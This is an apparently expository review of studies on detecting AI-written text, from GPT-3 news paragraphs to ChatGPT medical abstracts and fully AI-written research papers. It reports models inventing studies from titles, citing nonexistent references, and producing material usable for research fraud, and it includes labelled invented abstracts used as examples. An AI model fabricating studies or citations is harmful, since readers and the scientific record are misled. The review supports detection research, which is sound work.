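| Three practice texts, with answers and explanations | 55% |
| Three practice pairs, one text by a person and one by GPT-3 | 53% |

Only the practice texts improved accuracy significantly overall, and the improvement was not significant for stories, news or recipes taken separately. The workers who used these texts did read differently, as the share of their reasons about content doubled to 50% and the share about form fell to 33%. Their accuracy may have risen so little because 100 words often contain too few errors to identify GPT-3's writing. Agreement between workers also stayed low.

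In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) had Czech speakers compare 17 pairs of short passages, with one passage in each pair written by GPT-4o. Those told the answer after every pair were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who weren't. Without feedback, people made the most mistakes when they felt most certain.

Regular users of language models do far better. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) reports an experiment in which five such people recognized 93% of GPT-4o's articles and wrongly flagged fewer than 5% of the human ones. Four people with little such experience flagged about half of both. Across 300 articles from several models, the majority vote of the five was wrong only once. The five relied heavily on words that models overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament".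 Looking for such words is a good way to detect a machine's text, but it doesn't involve checking whether the claims agree. The articles were also for a general audience, and Russell and colleagues make no claim about scientific papers.

### How Scarecrow works

Readers in the Scarecrow study see one sentence from a real news article, which served as the prompt, and a paragraph that continues it. The paragraph comes from either a language model or the original article. Readers don't know which, and they don't have to guess. The paragraph is 80 to 145 tokens long, counting each word and punctuation mark as a token. Dou and colleagues used articles from January 2020 because GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so the model couldn't have copied them.

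For each error, a reader marks the shortest passage that contains it, picks one of ten categories, rates the severity from 1 to 3, and writes a short explanation.

| Category | What readers mark | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar and usage | Missing, extra, wrong or misplaced words | "Emoticons" in place of "emotions" |
| Off-prompt | Text that is unrelated to the prompt or contradicts it | The prompt reports record growth in China, and the text a shrinking economy |
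| Redundant | Repeated words or ideas | "Poor service or service that is bad" |
| Self-contradiction | A conflict with an earlier statement in the text | A mall puts staff on leave but has no plans to restrict their hours |
| Incoherent | Confusing text that fits none of the categories above | A man draws a map of cheese toast on a piece of toast |
| Bad math | Wrong calculations or conversions | £1,000 becomes $18,868 |
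| Encyclopedic | Facts the reader knows to be wrong | Justin Trudeau is prime minister of Japan |
| Commonsense | Violations of everyday knowledge | 100,000 astronauts live above the South Pole |
| Needs Google | Claims the reader would have to look up | The cost of electricity from a certain solar plant |
| Technical jargon | Words that require expertise | "Photovoltaic" |

Dou and colleagues class "Needs Google" and "technical jargon" as reader issues rather than errors, because these labels mean only that the reader can't judge a passage without help.

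The readers were online workers without special knowledge of language technology. They received $40 to complete a training course and had to score at least 90 out of 100 on its exercises. Ten of them annotated each paragraph independently. In all, they produced 13,056 annotations of 1,308 paragraphs and marked 41,862 passages.

Ten readers were useful because a single reader missed most of what the others found. On average, one reader marked only 9% of the words that at least one of the other nine had marked as self-contradiction. The figure was 14% for bad math and 31% for off-prompt text, which is easier to see. Some of the words that a reader left unmarked were probably marked by mistake by the others. Even so, paid readers evidently overlook contradictions easily, even in a paragraph of 100 words.

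Dou and colleagues also trained a version of RoBERTa, the model behind the GPT-2 detectors, to mark errors automatically. It found 96% of the words that readers had marked as needing a Google search to check, but none of the bad math. Only 8% of the words it marked as self-contradiction had been marked that way by readers.

### Which errors fell with size

The main comparison covers four models: GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters), GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion), GPT-3 (175 billion) and Grover, a news-trained model the same size as GPT-2 XL. The measure is the share of a paragraph's tokens that readers marked as errors, so a 10-token contradiction in a 100-token paragraph counts as 10%.

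| Category | Trend as models grew | Text by people |
|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedic, commonsense, incoherent | Fell | Lowest |
| Off-prompt, grammar and usage | Levelled off before GPT-3 | Lower than GPT-3 |
| Bad math | Levelled off before GPT-3 | No clear improvement on GPT-3 |
| Self-contradiction, redundant | Rose in some of the larger models | Lower again |

Surprisingly, GPT-2 Small contradicted itself less than most of the larger models, though its prose was the worst of the four. Dou and colleagues suggest that its text was so incoherent and off-topic that it rarely contained a clear claim for a later sentence to contradict.

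A simple calculation shows how a better writer can contradict itself more. A text with $n$ clear claims has

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

pairs of claims that might conflict. Suppose a weak model makes two clear claims in a paragraph and a strong one makes eight. The weak model has one pair and the strong one has 28. If the chance of a conflict is 5% per pair for the weak model and only 1% for the strong one, the weak model still averages 0.05 contradictions per paragraph and the strong one 0.28. Contradictions become less common only when the chance per pair falls faster than the number of pairs grows.

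The kind of repetition also changed. GPT-2 Small repeated words, as in "starting to start". GPT-3 repeated itself about as often, but for longer each time, because it kept rephrasing one idea. In one paragraph, it advises readers to think about the task and not about productivity, then to think about how to be productive right now.

Larger models improved most at avoiding sentences that were obviously absurd or false. Self-contradiction, the category closest to a failure of global coherence, did not decrease steadily with model size.

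### The effect of sampling settings

For these comparisons, every model used nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.96, a temperature of 1 and no repetition penalty. Dou and colleagues then tried other settings with GPT-3 and found differences as large as those between models. Under greedy decoding without a penalty, readers marked more errors in GPT-3's text than in GPT-2 XL's, though GPT-2 XL has less than a hundredth as many parameters. When a frequency penalty was added to greedy decoding, readers marked about as few errors in GPT-3's text as in text written by people.

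OpenAI's interface has a frequency penalty setting, which subtracts a fixed amount from a token's score for each time the token has already appeared. Without it, GPT-3 had the same trade-off as GPT-2: its text wandered at more random settings and repeated itself at less random ones. A penalty of 1 largely stopped the repetition, so the least random settings became the best.

GPT-3's text and the human text received similar numbers of marks, but by one estimate GPT-3 made roughly five times as many real errors. One of the researchers reread 160 marked passages, half from GPT-3 at its best setting and half from people, and judged whether each was really an error. The researcher set aside marks on the human text that concerned links and advertisements left over from web pages. Of the remaining marks, an estimated 48% on GPT-3's text were real errors, compared with 9% on the human text. The estimate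 is rough because only one person judged the passages, but it shows that people who are asked to find errors will mark some in good text too.

This penalty grows with every use of a word, so it would do more harm than the repetition penalty described earlier to a scientific paper, which has to reuse its terms. At a temperature of 1, it divides the odds of choosing "patients" over an unused word by about 20 after three uses and by about 22,000 after ten.

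Settings also make it harder to judge GPT-3 from a single text. The ten identical rows in the joke article's results table, for instance, may be due to the settings as much as to the model.

### Lay readers and technical text

Scarecrow depends on readers who can recognize an error when they see one. The following abstract is invented to show what happens when they can't:

> We gave oral iron to 60 adults with iron-deficiency anemia for eight weeks. Every participant had a hemoglobin concentration of at least 150 g/L at the start. Serum ferritin, the protein that carries iron through the blood, rose from 9 to 31 µg/L. By the end, 42 of the 60 participants (80%) had normal iron stores. Oral iron is therefore a safe treatment for anemia.

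| Passage | Probable mark by a lay reader | What a specialist would see |
|---|---|---|
| Hemoglobin of at least 150 g/L | Technical jargon or needs Google | Self-contradiction: anemia means too little hemoglobin, and 150 g/L is a healthy level |
| Ferritin carries iron through the blood | Needs Google | Encyclopedic error: ferritin stores iron, and transferrin carries it |
| A rise from 9 to 31 µg/L | Technical jargon or needs Google | No error |
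| 42 of 60 is 80% | Bad math | Bad math: it is 70% |
| Oral iron is safe | None | The study reports nothing about side effects |

A lay reader can catch the wrong percentage but, without knowing the terms, can't tell the contradiction, the false statement and the correct measurement apart. The contradiction is the most serious fault, because these people did not have the condition the study was meant to treat.

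None of the ten categories really fits the unsupported conclusion, because it isn't confusing and doesn't conflict with anything in the abstract. A specialist might mark it as incoherent for lack of a better category. In science, an unsupported conclusion is more serious than most of the faults on the list.

Counting reader issues as errors would make a good research paper look worse than a vague imitation of one. Even in news, readers marked more jargon and more claims to look up in text written by people than in any model's text, because reporters give specific names, dates and figures. They marked jargon most often in articles about business, health, science and technology. Dou and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving reader issues out when they compared settings.

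Academic experience alone may not solve the problem. In a study by Fiedler and Döpke, which *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) reviews, 63 university lecturers recognized only 57% of AI-written excerpts in the style of German academic theses, and 64% of the human ones. (Specialists who judged abstracts in their own field are the subject of the next section.)

### From a paragraph to a long text

Dou and colleagues kept to single paragraphs because longer texts are harder to annotate and introduce other kinds of error. This excludes most of the places where a paper can contradict itself. Suppose a paper has 25 paragraphs with eight claims each. Its 200 claims form 19,900 pairs, of which only 700, or 3.5%, lie within one paragraph. Most of the other pairs concern unrelated matters, but some could conflict, such as the sample sizes given in the methods and in the results. A reader who sees one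 paragraph at a time can't tell whether those two figures agree.

Short extracts remain common. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) had people compare 35-word openings, and acknowledges that this can't reveal long-range coherence.

In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) had three professional copy-editors mark passages in longer texts, which were news articles averaging 871 words, some written by people and some by models such as GPT-4o. For any two editors, between 64% and 80% of the marked passages overlapped. The editors also judged whether each text as a whole was "slop", meaning poor AI-generated writing. Their agreement on this was close to chance across all the texts, which included short answers to search queries, but somewhat better on the news articles alone. This supports the idea behind Scarecrow, that people agree more readily on where a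 text is bad than on how bad it is.

The editors took 10 to 15 minutes to mark each article. A language model could save that time, but OpenAI's GPT-5 was a poor substitute. When Shaib and colleagues had it look only for coherence problems in the news articles, it marked only 2% of the text that the editors had marked for such problems.

Models have also struggled to judge much longer documents as a whole. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, compared model judges with human experts on texts averaging about 9,250 tokens, including scientific surveys and medical reviews. The 32 combinations of model and instructions they tested agreed with the experts 56% of the time on average, and the best reached 67%. On the medical reviews the average was 50%, no better than guessing which of two texts the experts preferred. GPT-5.2 gave contradictory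 verdicts on 56% of those pairs when the researchers swapped the order of the two texts.

In one case, the model judge Qwen3-Max failed much as the online workers did when they judged GPT-3 by its style. A user had asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation is uncertain. The answer was about 12,000 tokens long, mostly well-organized background, with only a few sentences on the orientation. Qwen3-Max scored it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87.

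*Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Two judging methods based on a newer model, Qwen3.5-27B, detected all nine kinds of deliberate damage to a text at the highest severity. But the test combined the ratings of many passages to compare whole collections, so a judge can do well by giving damaged texts lower scores on average, without finding which sentence in a paper contradicts another.

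## ChatGPT abstracts before blinded reviewers

The online workers who marked GPT-3's errors often lacked the knowledge to judge a technical claim. Medical researchers should be better at judging medical abstracts. A group led by Catherine Gao at Northwestern University tested this after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. They posted a preprint in late December and published the final paper in April 2023.

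Gao's group took 50 abstracts from recent issues of *The New England Journal of Medicine*, *JAMA*, *The BMJ*, *The Lancet* and *Nature Medicine*. For each one, they asked ChatGPT to write an abstract from the article's title in the journal's style, and kept the first answer. The prompt included a link to the article, but ChatGPT couldn't open web pages at the time. Its training text ended in September 2021, over a year before the articles came out, so it had to invent every study from the title.

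Four team members acted as reviewers, working in pairs. For each title, an electronic coin toss determined which reviewer got the real abstract and which got the generated one. Each reviewer read 25 abstracts, knowing that some were generated but not which, and labeled each as real or generated.

### What the reviewers noticed

The reviewers caught 34 of the 50 generated abstracts (68%) and wrongly flagged 7 of the 50 real ones (14%). These rates are imprecise because the samples are small. If the judgments were independent, the 95% confidence intervals are about 54% to 79% for the fakes caught and 7% to 26% for the false positives. The reviewers also knew they were looking for fakes, which journal reviewers normally don't.

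The reviewers found it surprisingly hard to tell generated abstracts from real ones. The abstracts they suspected of being generated seemed vague, superficial and formulaic. They also paid attention to small details, such as alternative spellings and whether an abstract gave a clinical trial registration number.

ChatGPT was poor at following each journal's format. *Nature Medicine* prints its abstracts as a single paragraph, while *JAMA* uses headings such as "Design, Setting, and Participants". Only eight of the 50 generated abstracts had the right headings. The preprint gave this as 8%, but the published paper has the correct figure, 16%.

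The invented sample sizes were more convincing. Gao's group found a correlation of 0.76 between the logarithms of the real and invented sizes. On a logarithmic scale, the difference between 100 and 1,000 patients counts the same as the difference between 1,000 and 10,000. ChatGPT gave studies of hypertension many more patients than studies of rarer diseases such as monkeypox, so a reader who checked only whether the size was reasonable would usually have found nothing wrong.

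### The detector and its AUROC

The group also ran all 100 abstracts through OpenAI's old GPT-2 detector, which gives each text a "fake" score. The median score was 99.98% for the generated abstracts and 0.02% for the real ones. But a quarter of the generated abstracts scored below 13%, so a journal that flagged only scores above 50% would have missed them.

One way to judge a detector without fixing a threshold is to try every possible threshold and plot the share of generated texts caught against the share of human texts wrongly flagged. The result is the receiver operating characteristic curve, and the area under it is the AUROC. It also equals the probability that a randomly chosen generated text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human one, with a tie counting as half:

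$$\text{AUROC}=P(s_{\text{gen}}>s_{\text{human}})+\tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{gen}}=s_{\text{human}})$$

The GPT-2 detector had an area under the ROC curve of 0.94, where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Pairing each of the 50 generated abstracts with each of the 50 real ones gives 2,500 pairs, and the detector ranked the equivalent of about 2,350 of them correctly.

A journal still has to choose a threshold score. The best threshold for these abstracts was only 1.46%, at which the detector caught 86% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 6% of the real abstracts. Gao's group chose it using the same 100 abstracts, so it would probably do worse on new ones. Scientific American's *Research Summaries Written by AI Fool Scientists*, which covered the preprint, reported that the detector caught 66% of the fakes, presumably with a higher threshold.

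The detector gave similar scores to the fake abstracts that the reviewers caught and the ones they missed. The sample was small, so this is weak evidence that the reviewers and the detector were responding to different features.

Plagiarism checkers did not help identify the generated abstracts, because ChatGPT's wording was new. One free checker found a median match of 0% for the generated abstracts and 62.5% for the real ones, which were already online.

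### How often a flag would be right

As with the GPT-2 detector, far fewer flags would be correct at a journal, where fakes are rarer than in the test. If 1% of 10,000 submissions had generated abstracts, reviewers as good as Gao's would flag 68 of the 100 fakes and 1,386 of the 9,900 real abstracts, so only 4.7% of their flags would be correct. In general, if a share $\pi$ of submissions is generated, and reviewers flag a share $r$ of the fakes and a share $f$ of the real abstracts, then

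$$\text{precision}=\frac{r\pi}{r\pi+f(1-\pi)}$$

| Share of submissions generated | Correct flags, reviewers | Correct flags, detector at its best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 93% |
| 10% | 35% | 61% |
| 1% | 4.7% | 12.6% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.4% |

If ChatGPT had written 1% of the abstracts, half of the reviewers' flags would be correct only if they wrongly flagged no more than about 0.7% of the real abstracts. Their actual rate was about 20 times that.

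The true base rate today depends on what counts as generated. Wholly invented studies are probably rare, though nobody can count the ones that go unnoticed. Using AI to help with the writing has become normal. *90%的生物医学论文有AI辅助迹象* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes an estimate that nearly 90% of the biomedical papers published in December 2025 show signs of AI assistance, based on words that language models overuse.

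At that rate, almost any flag for AI involvement would be correct, but an editor would learn very little from it. Andrew Gray of University College London points out in the same report that detectors can't distinguish text that a model wrote from text that it only polished. An editor wants to know whether the study took place, and the share of submissions describing studies that didn't could still be 1% or less.

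### A coherent abstract and a true one

The following abstract is invented:

> We randomly assigned 420 adults with high blood pressure to a daily potassium supplement or placebo for 12 weeks. Systolic pressure fell by 9 mmHg with potassium and by 3 mmHg with placebo, a difference of 6 mmHg (95% confidence interval, 4 to 8). Potassium supplements lowered systolic pressure over 12 weeks in adults with high blood pressure.

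This abstract is globally coherent. The difference between 9 and 3 is 6, the interval is centred on 6, and the conclusion claims no more than the results support. If each group had 210 people, the interval also implies a realistic standard deviation of about 10 mmHg for individual changes in blood pressure. But the trial never took place, and readers can't tell this from the text because an abstract summarises data without including them.

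A language model can keep an abstract consistent more easily than a full paper, because an abstract makes fewer claims and the usual headings put them in a sensible order. To find out whether the study happened, a reader has to check sources outside the abstract, such as the trial's entry in a public register or the patient data.

Abstracts of real studies can also be incoherent. Kim, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Reproducibility of the Structured Abstracts Generated by ChatGPT and Bard*, repeated Gao's experiment in spine surgery. They report in their abstract that reviewers recognized 55.9% of the generated abstracts, "62/128", but 62 out of 128 is 48.4%. The 55.9% is the share of the reviewers' "AI" verdicts that were correct, 62 out of 111.

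Their main results show how far coherence and truth can come apart. They gave 60 real titles to ChatGPT and to Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, which refused six of them. The invented sample sizes tracked the real ones very closely, with a correlation of about 0.95 for both programs. The conclusions often didn't match:

| Program | Conclusion agreed with the real study | Conclusion disagreed |
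|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 39 (65%) | 21 (35%) |
| Bard | 36 (67%) | 18 (33%) |

Even the matching conclusions aren't evidence that the programs had any information about the studies beyond their titles. Titles often hint at the result, and a program that always concluded that the operation worked would be right about many published papers. Kim and colleagues say that Bard could search the web, but it did no better than ChatGPT.

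Some of the reaction to Gao's preprint also missed this distinction. Sandra Wachter, who studies technology and regulation at Oxford, worried in Scientific American about experts being unable "to determine what's true or not". But the reviewers only had to decide who wrote each abstract, and people can invent studies too. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan called detection "irrelevant" and thought the question was whether ChatGPT could write an accurate and compelling abstract. He was right about that, but he was wrong to think that serious scientists were unlikely to use ChatGPT to write abstracts.

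A model that has the paper in its prompt doesn't need to invent anything, but it can still get the study wrong. In *Comparisons of Quality, Correctness, and Similarity Between ChatGPT-Generated and Human-Written Abstracts*, ChatGPT wrote abstracts for 30 research papers from their full text, and three of the abstracts had wrong conclusions. Eight experts judged whether ChatGPT or people had written the abstracts. They were always right about unstructured abstracts, but only 84% right about those with four subheadings. A fixed format seems to hide some of the differences between ChatGPT's writing and people's.

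*ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial in which well-structured prose persuaded acute-care physicians to trust completely fabricated abstracts. Models differ widely in how often they produce material usable for fraud. According to *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper* (Gibney, 2026), researchers found that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 did so about 1% of the time and xAI's Grok-3 more than 30%.

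### Depth and consistency

Gao's reviewers complained of vagueness, and in *AI vs. Human*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2023) looked into what was missing. Two doctoral students in computer science judged whether a person or ChatGPT had written each of 20 abstracts and 20 encyclopedia-style descriptions. Their F1 score was 74.7% for the abstracts but only 57.5% for the descriptions. According to Ma and colleagues, the abstracts were easier to identify because an abstract should report something new, whereas a description of a familiar concept repeats what many training texts contain. ChatGPT's abstracts gave no specific reason for the research, described no concrete method and offered little but generalities.

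As in the GPT-3 joke article, such vagueness also made the abstracts less likely to contradict themselves.

Ma and colleagues also compared nearly 5,000 computer science and biomedical abstracts, about half of them written by GPT-3. They used SciBERT, a language model trained on scientific papers, to turn each sentence into a list of numbers, then measured how similar the lists were. GPT-3's abstracts were more similar to their titles than human abstracts were, but the sentences within them were less similar to one another. Ma and colleagues call this lower internal consistency, but the measure doesn't justify that description, because similar sentences can contradict each other ("sleep improved" and "sleep did not improve"), and a method and a result can be consistent while having few words in common.

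Ma and colleagues also report that the generated abstracts contained more self-contradiction, which would be stronger evidence. But the scores came from a program trained on the Scarecrow annotations, which cover news. The Scarecrow researchers' own program was very poor at finding contradictions, and Ma and colleagues' version may have been detecting style instead. Style was enough to identify the generated abstracts, since flagging every abstract that SciBERT could easily predict gave an F1 of 94%, well above the students' score.

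The factual errors are easier to confirm. ChatGPT wrote an encyclopedia entry on natural language generation with four references. Two had wrong details, and Ma and colleagues could not find the other two. ChatGPT then cited all four in a fluent, orderly survey of related work and described what each supposedly showed, including the two that did not exist. Ma and colleagues suggested having models retrieve real papers before they write, an approach that has since become common.

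Later models may have closed the gap in how coherent an abstract seems. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Scientific Writing* compares 23 abstracts each from people, ChatGPT and DeepSeek. Both models' abstracts had higher median scores for clarity and coherence than the human ones, and their scores varied less. This result doesn't directly contradict Ma and colleagues, since a grader's impression of coherence is different from a count of contradictions.

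### Later tests of human judges

Several groups have since repeated Gao's experiment in other specialties. Stadler, Sudah and colleagues (2025) repeated it most closely in *Identification of ChatGPT-Generated Abstracts Within Shoulder and Elbow Surgery Poses a Challenge*. They gave ChatGPT only the titles of 25 articles from 2023 and showed the real and generated abstracts to eight experienced reviewers. Hack, Resnik and colleagues (2026) ran the best test of current models in *Confidence without consensus?*, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash.

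| Study | What the model received | Generated abstracts caught | Human abstracts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao's group | Title and journal | 68% | 14% |
| Kim and colleagues | Title and journal | 48% | 44% |
| Stadler and colleagues | Title | 62% | 38% |
| Hack and colleagues | Text of the paper | 49% | 38% |

A reviewer who flags abstracts at random will flag the same share of generated and real abstracts, so the gap between the last two columns measures how well reviewers can tell them apart. The gap was 54 percentage points for Gao's reviewers and between 5 and 24 points in the later studies. Better models can't fully explain the drop, because Kim and colleagues used ChatGPT only a few months after Gao's group did. The reviewers and specialties also differed, and all the samples were small.

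In the reasons Stadler and colleagues collected, reviewers mostly cited unrealistic data when they correctly identified a generated abstract, and writing style when they mistook a human-written abstract for a generated one. Checking whether the numbers make sense is therefore a better strategy than judging the writing style, at least when the model has made the numbers up.

In the study by Hack and colleagues, that strategy had little to work with. The models received the text of 15 urology papers published in 2025 or 2026, without titles or authors, and had instructions to use only the numbers in it. Eight urologists, seven of them still in training, read the 15 published abstracts and 45 generated ones. The results depended on the model:

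| Author of the abstract | Judged to be AI |
|---|---|
| People | 37.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% |

The urologists flagged Claude's abstracts hardly more often than human-written ones. GPT-5.5's were easier to recognize, possibly because they included about 66 numbers each, compared with 30 in the human-written abstracts. This is nearly the opposite of the vagueness that Gao's reviewers noticed in 2022, yet the urologists still gave generic wording and a lack of clinical detail as their main reasons for suspecting AI.

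The reviewers' confidence did not predict whether they were right, and they agreed on which abstracts were suspicious about as often as expected by chance. Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was −0.009. If 1% of submissions were generated and reviewers performed as these did, only about 1.3% of the abstracts they flagged would be generated.

Hack and colleagues tested whether reviewers could recognize a model's writing, not whether they could spot invented research. If the models followed their instructions, the generated abstracts were as true as the published ones, so failing to spot them didn't harm the scientific record. The results can't show how well specialists would spot a study that a current model had made up from a title. Stadler and colleagues' reviewers relied on unrealistic data to spot invented studies, and newer models may produce less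 of it.

Readers in *LLM or Human?* (2026) could label an abstract as written by a human, generated by a model, or written by a human and edited by a model. They correctly labeled only 3 of 33 fully generated abstracts and took 20 for purely human work. Few seem to have believed that a model could write a whole abstract alone.

The most favorable result for human judges comes from a real conference. For *Evaluating science* (2024), Shcherbiak, Habibnia and colleagues had ChatGPT invent 20 abstracts for a 2023 meeting on decision-making and mixed them with the real submissions. On scales from 0 to 10, reviewers rated the generated abstracts about 4 points higher than the real ones for likelihood of AI authorship and nearly 3 points lower for research quality. When GPT-4 reviewed the abstracts, its ratings of the two groups did not differ significantly on either question.

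These reviewers had some advantages. They read abstracts only in their own subfields and knew that one of their four would be generated. The abstracts could be as long as 700 words. ChatGPT was given only the name of a subfield, so it had to invent the topic as well as the study.

A full paper gives a reviewer more chances to find a contradiction than an abstract does, but only if the reviewer compares its parts. According to ENTtoday, Öztürk and colleagues (2025) gave reviewers a full manuscript written by GPT-4o, and 78.6% of them did not realize it was machine-generated.

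## Testing whether the parts of a paper connect

Most earlier tests used abstracts or single paragraphs. *Science or Slop?* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined complete papers. It defines "scientific slop" as recurring breakdowns in how a paper's reasoning connects, even though each part looks plausible. This is close to local coherence without global coherence. The study paired 390 AI-written papers with human-written ones and counted six kinds of fault in both.

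### Where the AI-written papers came from

FARS (Fully Automated Research System) wrote 143 of the papers. Unlike GPT-3 in the joke article, it runs the experiments it reports. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe its four stages in *FARS*. In the first, language models search the literature and propose a hypothesis. In the second, they turn it into an ordered list of experiments. The third stage runs the experiments on a cluster of 160 graphics processors, and the fourth writes the paper. The writing stage links each main claim to the experiment that supports it before drafting, and afterwards checks the numbers in the draft against the saved results.

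The first public run began on 12 February 2026, according to *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (2026). It produced 166 papers on AI in 417 hours, at about $1,120 each. The developers released all of them, including the weak ones, so the papers are much better evidence of typical output than a hand-picked article.

The other 247 papers came from Agents4Science, an online conference held in October 2025 for research with an AI model as first author. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the conference received 253 complete papers and accepted 48. People could be co-authors, and many contributed a good deal. AI was reported to have done at least 95% of the work at every stage in only 23.3% of the submissions. A program that searched for each reference on the web flagged at least one as possibly invented in 56%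 of the papers.

### Finding a human paper for each

For each AI paper, Oh and colleagues looked for a human counterpart among the papers it cited. If none qualified, they searched the papers accepted to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference. A counterpart had to come from the main program of a leading venue and make the same kind of contribution as the AI paper, such as a new method or a survey. As evidence of human authorship, they required either a first version from 2024 or earlier, or an AI share of at most 5% according to the detector Pangram. They chose the qualifying paper closest in topic.

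All 143 FARS papers in the collection have a counterpart that meets these rules, but only 185 of the Agents4Science papers do. For the other 62, many of them on physics, biology or medicine, Oh and colleagues accepted looser matches. In 22 cases the two papers share at most a general area.

The date rule is not strict either, because ChatGPT had been out for two years by the end of 2024 and some of the "human" papers may contain its text. That would make the two groups more alike, so it probably doesn't exaggerate the results.

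### The six measures

Each measure divides a paper into units and counts how many of them have a particular fault:

| Measure | Unit | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-section references | A section, or a labeled figure, table or equation | No other section refers to it |
| Macro redundancy | A sentence of at least eight words | At least half of it repeats eight-word sequences from an earlier section |
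| Argument graph | A key claim in the introduction | The sentence that best supports the claim comes after it |
| Citation isolation | A sentence with a citation, in the introduction or related work | It discusses one work without connecting it to another |
| Figure exposition | One of six kinds of explanatory content, such as a legend or numbered steps | The diagram of the method contains it |
| Evidence gap | The whole paper | It has a table of results but no concrete example |

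The score is the share of units with the fault. If a paper has $n$ units for a measure and $k$ of them have the fault, then

$$\text{score}=\frac{k}{n}$$

A score of 0 is the best possible and 1 the worst.

Ordinary code can do most of the counting, but the argument graph needs two language models. One picks out the key claims. The other calculates how much more probable each claim becomes when a different sentence from the introduction precedes it. If the claim's tokens are $c_1,\dots,c_m$ and the other sentence is $r$, the average gain per token is

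$$\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{t=2}^{m}\log\frac{P(c_t\mid r,c_1,\dots,c_{t-1})}{P(c_t\mid c_1,\dots,c_{t-1})}$$

The fraction compares each token's probability with and without $r$ in front of the claim. The sentence with the largest gain counts as the claim's support. But a sentence can make a claim easier to predict without being a reason to believe it, for instance because they share many words.

### Scoring a small paper

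Suppose a paper on predicting bus delays has an introduction, a method section, results and a conclusion, plus one equation, one diagram and two tables. That makes eight units that other sections could refer to. The results section refers back to the equation, and the conclusion refers to the first table. None of the remaining six units is mentioned in another section, so the score is 6/8, or 0.75. Even if the results section discusses the second table at length, the score stays the same, because the table is in that section.

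The abstract contains this sentence:

> The model predicts bus delays from weather and traffic records with an average error of four minutes.

And the conclusion contains this one:

> In summary, the model predicts bus delays from weather and traffic records, which helps passengers plan.

The second sentence has 16 words, and 10 of them repeat an unbroken stretch of the first. That is more than half, so the sentence counts as recycled. If it is the only recycled sentence among 20 that are long enough to include, the macro redundancy score is 1/20, or 0.05.

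Oh and colleagues average the measures in pairs, then average the three results to get one score for the paper. The first pair, cross-section references and redundancy, gives the bus paper 0.40 for structure.

Now suppose the first table gives the average error as nine minutes, not four. Neither score changes, and none of the other four measures would detect the contradiction. The six measures test whether parts of a paper refer to and build on each other, which is only indirect evidence about whether they agree. *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* (2026) evaluates complete AI-written papers more directly, scoring false claims separately from presentation.

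### How well the measures identified the AI paper

The AI paper had the higher combined score in 85.9% of the pairs, with ties counting as half. Binoculars, the best token-level detector in the comparison, scores a text by how predictable its words are, and it ordered 68.7% of the pairs correctly. The better of two AI reviewers that read the full text ordered 68.5% correctly.

| Method | Pairs ordered correctly | AI papers caught when 5% of human papers are flagged |
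|---|---|---|
| Cross-section references alone | 90.5% | 64.8% |
| All six measures combined | 85.9% | 27.2% |
| Figure exposition alone | 80.9% | 36.4% |
| Citation isolation alone | 79.3% | 44.4% |
| Evidence gap alone | 76.4% | 0% |
| Macro redundancy alone | 72.3% | 46.7% |
| Binoculars | 68.7% | 23.8% |
| CycleReviewer (AI reviewer) | 68.5% | 5.4% |
| The AI Scientist's reviewer | 61.5% | 14.6% |
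| Argument graph alone | 58.6% | 15.9% |

The last column matters more to an editor, who has no matched human paper to compare a submission with. At a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of human papers, the combined score caught 27.2% of the AI papers, hardly more than Binoculars did. Counting cross-references alone would have worked better on both tests. The argument graph, which comes closest to measuring reasoning, was only slightly better than guessing.

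The competing methods were also fairly weak. Binoculars ran on a language model from 2023. The AI reviewers used small, older models and rated the quality of each paper rather than judging who wrote it. Pangram would have been harder to beat, but Oh and colleagues used it only to screen human papers and to analyze ICLR submissions separately.

### Quality or authorship

The human papers were all good enough for a leading venue, but Agents4Science rejected 199 of its 247 papers in the collection. Human reviewers gave the FARS papers an average score of 3.23 on a scale from 0 to 10, where 6 is the threshold for acceptance. A measure that only separated weak papers from strong ones could therefore do well on these pairs without detecting anything specific to AI.

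Oh and colleagues' results suggest that this accounts for part of the accuracy. They scored 1,177 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025, for which the conference publishes ratings and decisions. In every year, a rejected paper was more likely than not to score worse than an accepted one. When they converted the scores into estimated probabilities of AI authorship, the average fell from 26% for papers that reviewers had rated 2 to 12% for papers rated 9. ChatGPT did not exist in 2017, so the measures must be detecting something that weak human papers share with AI papers.

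Oh and colleagues consider this a strength because it ties the faults to weaknesses that reviewers already penalize. That is a reasonable defense of the measures as a guide to quality, but it makes the 85.9% figure hard to interpret as a result about AI writing. Pairing the AI papers with rejected human papers would better separate the two explanations. The link with ratings is also only a correlation. Careful researchers may run better experiments and also refer to their tables more often, even if reviewers don't care about the references.

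A further analysis of 691 submissions from 2026 found that papers with worse scores also received lower marks for soundness, presentation and contribution. But Oh and colleagues deliberately included papers with a large share of AI text, most of which were rejected, so the effects of AI use and of quality are hard to separate in this sample.

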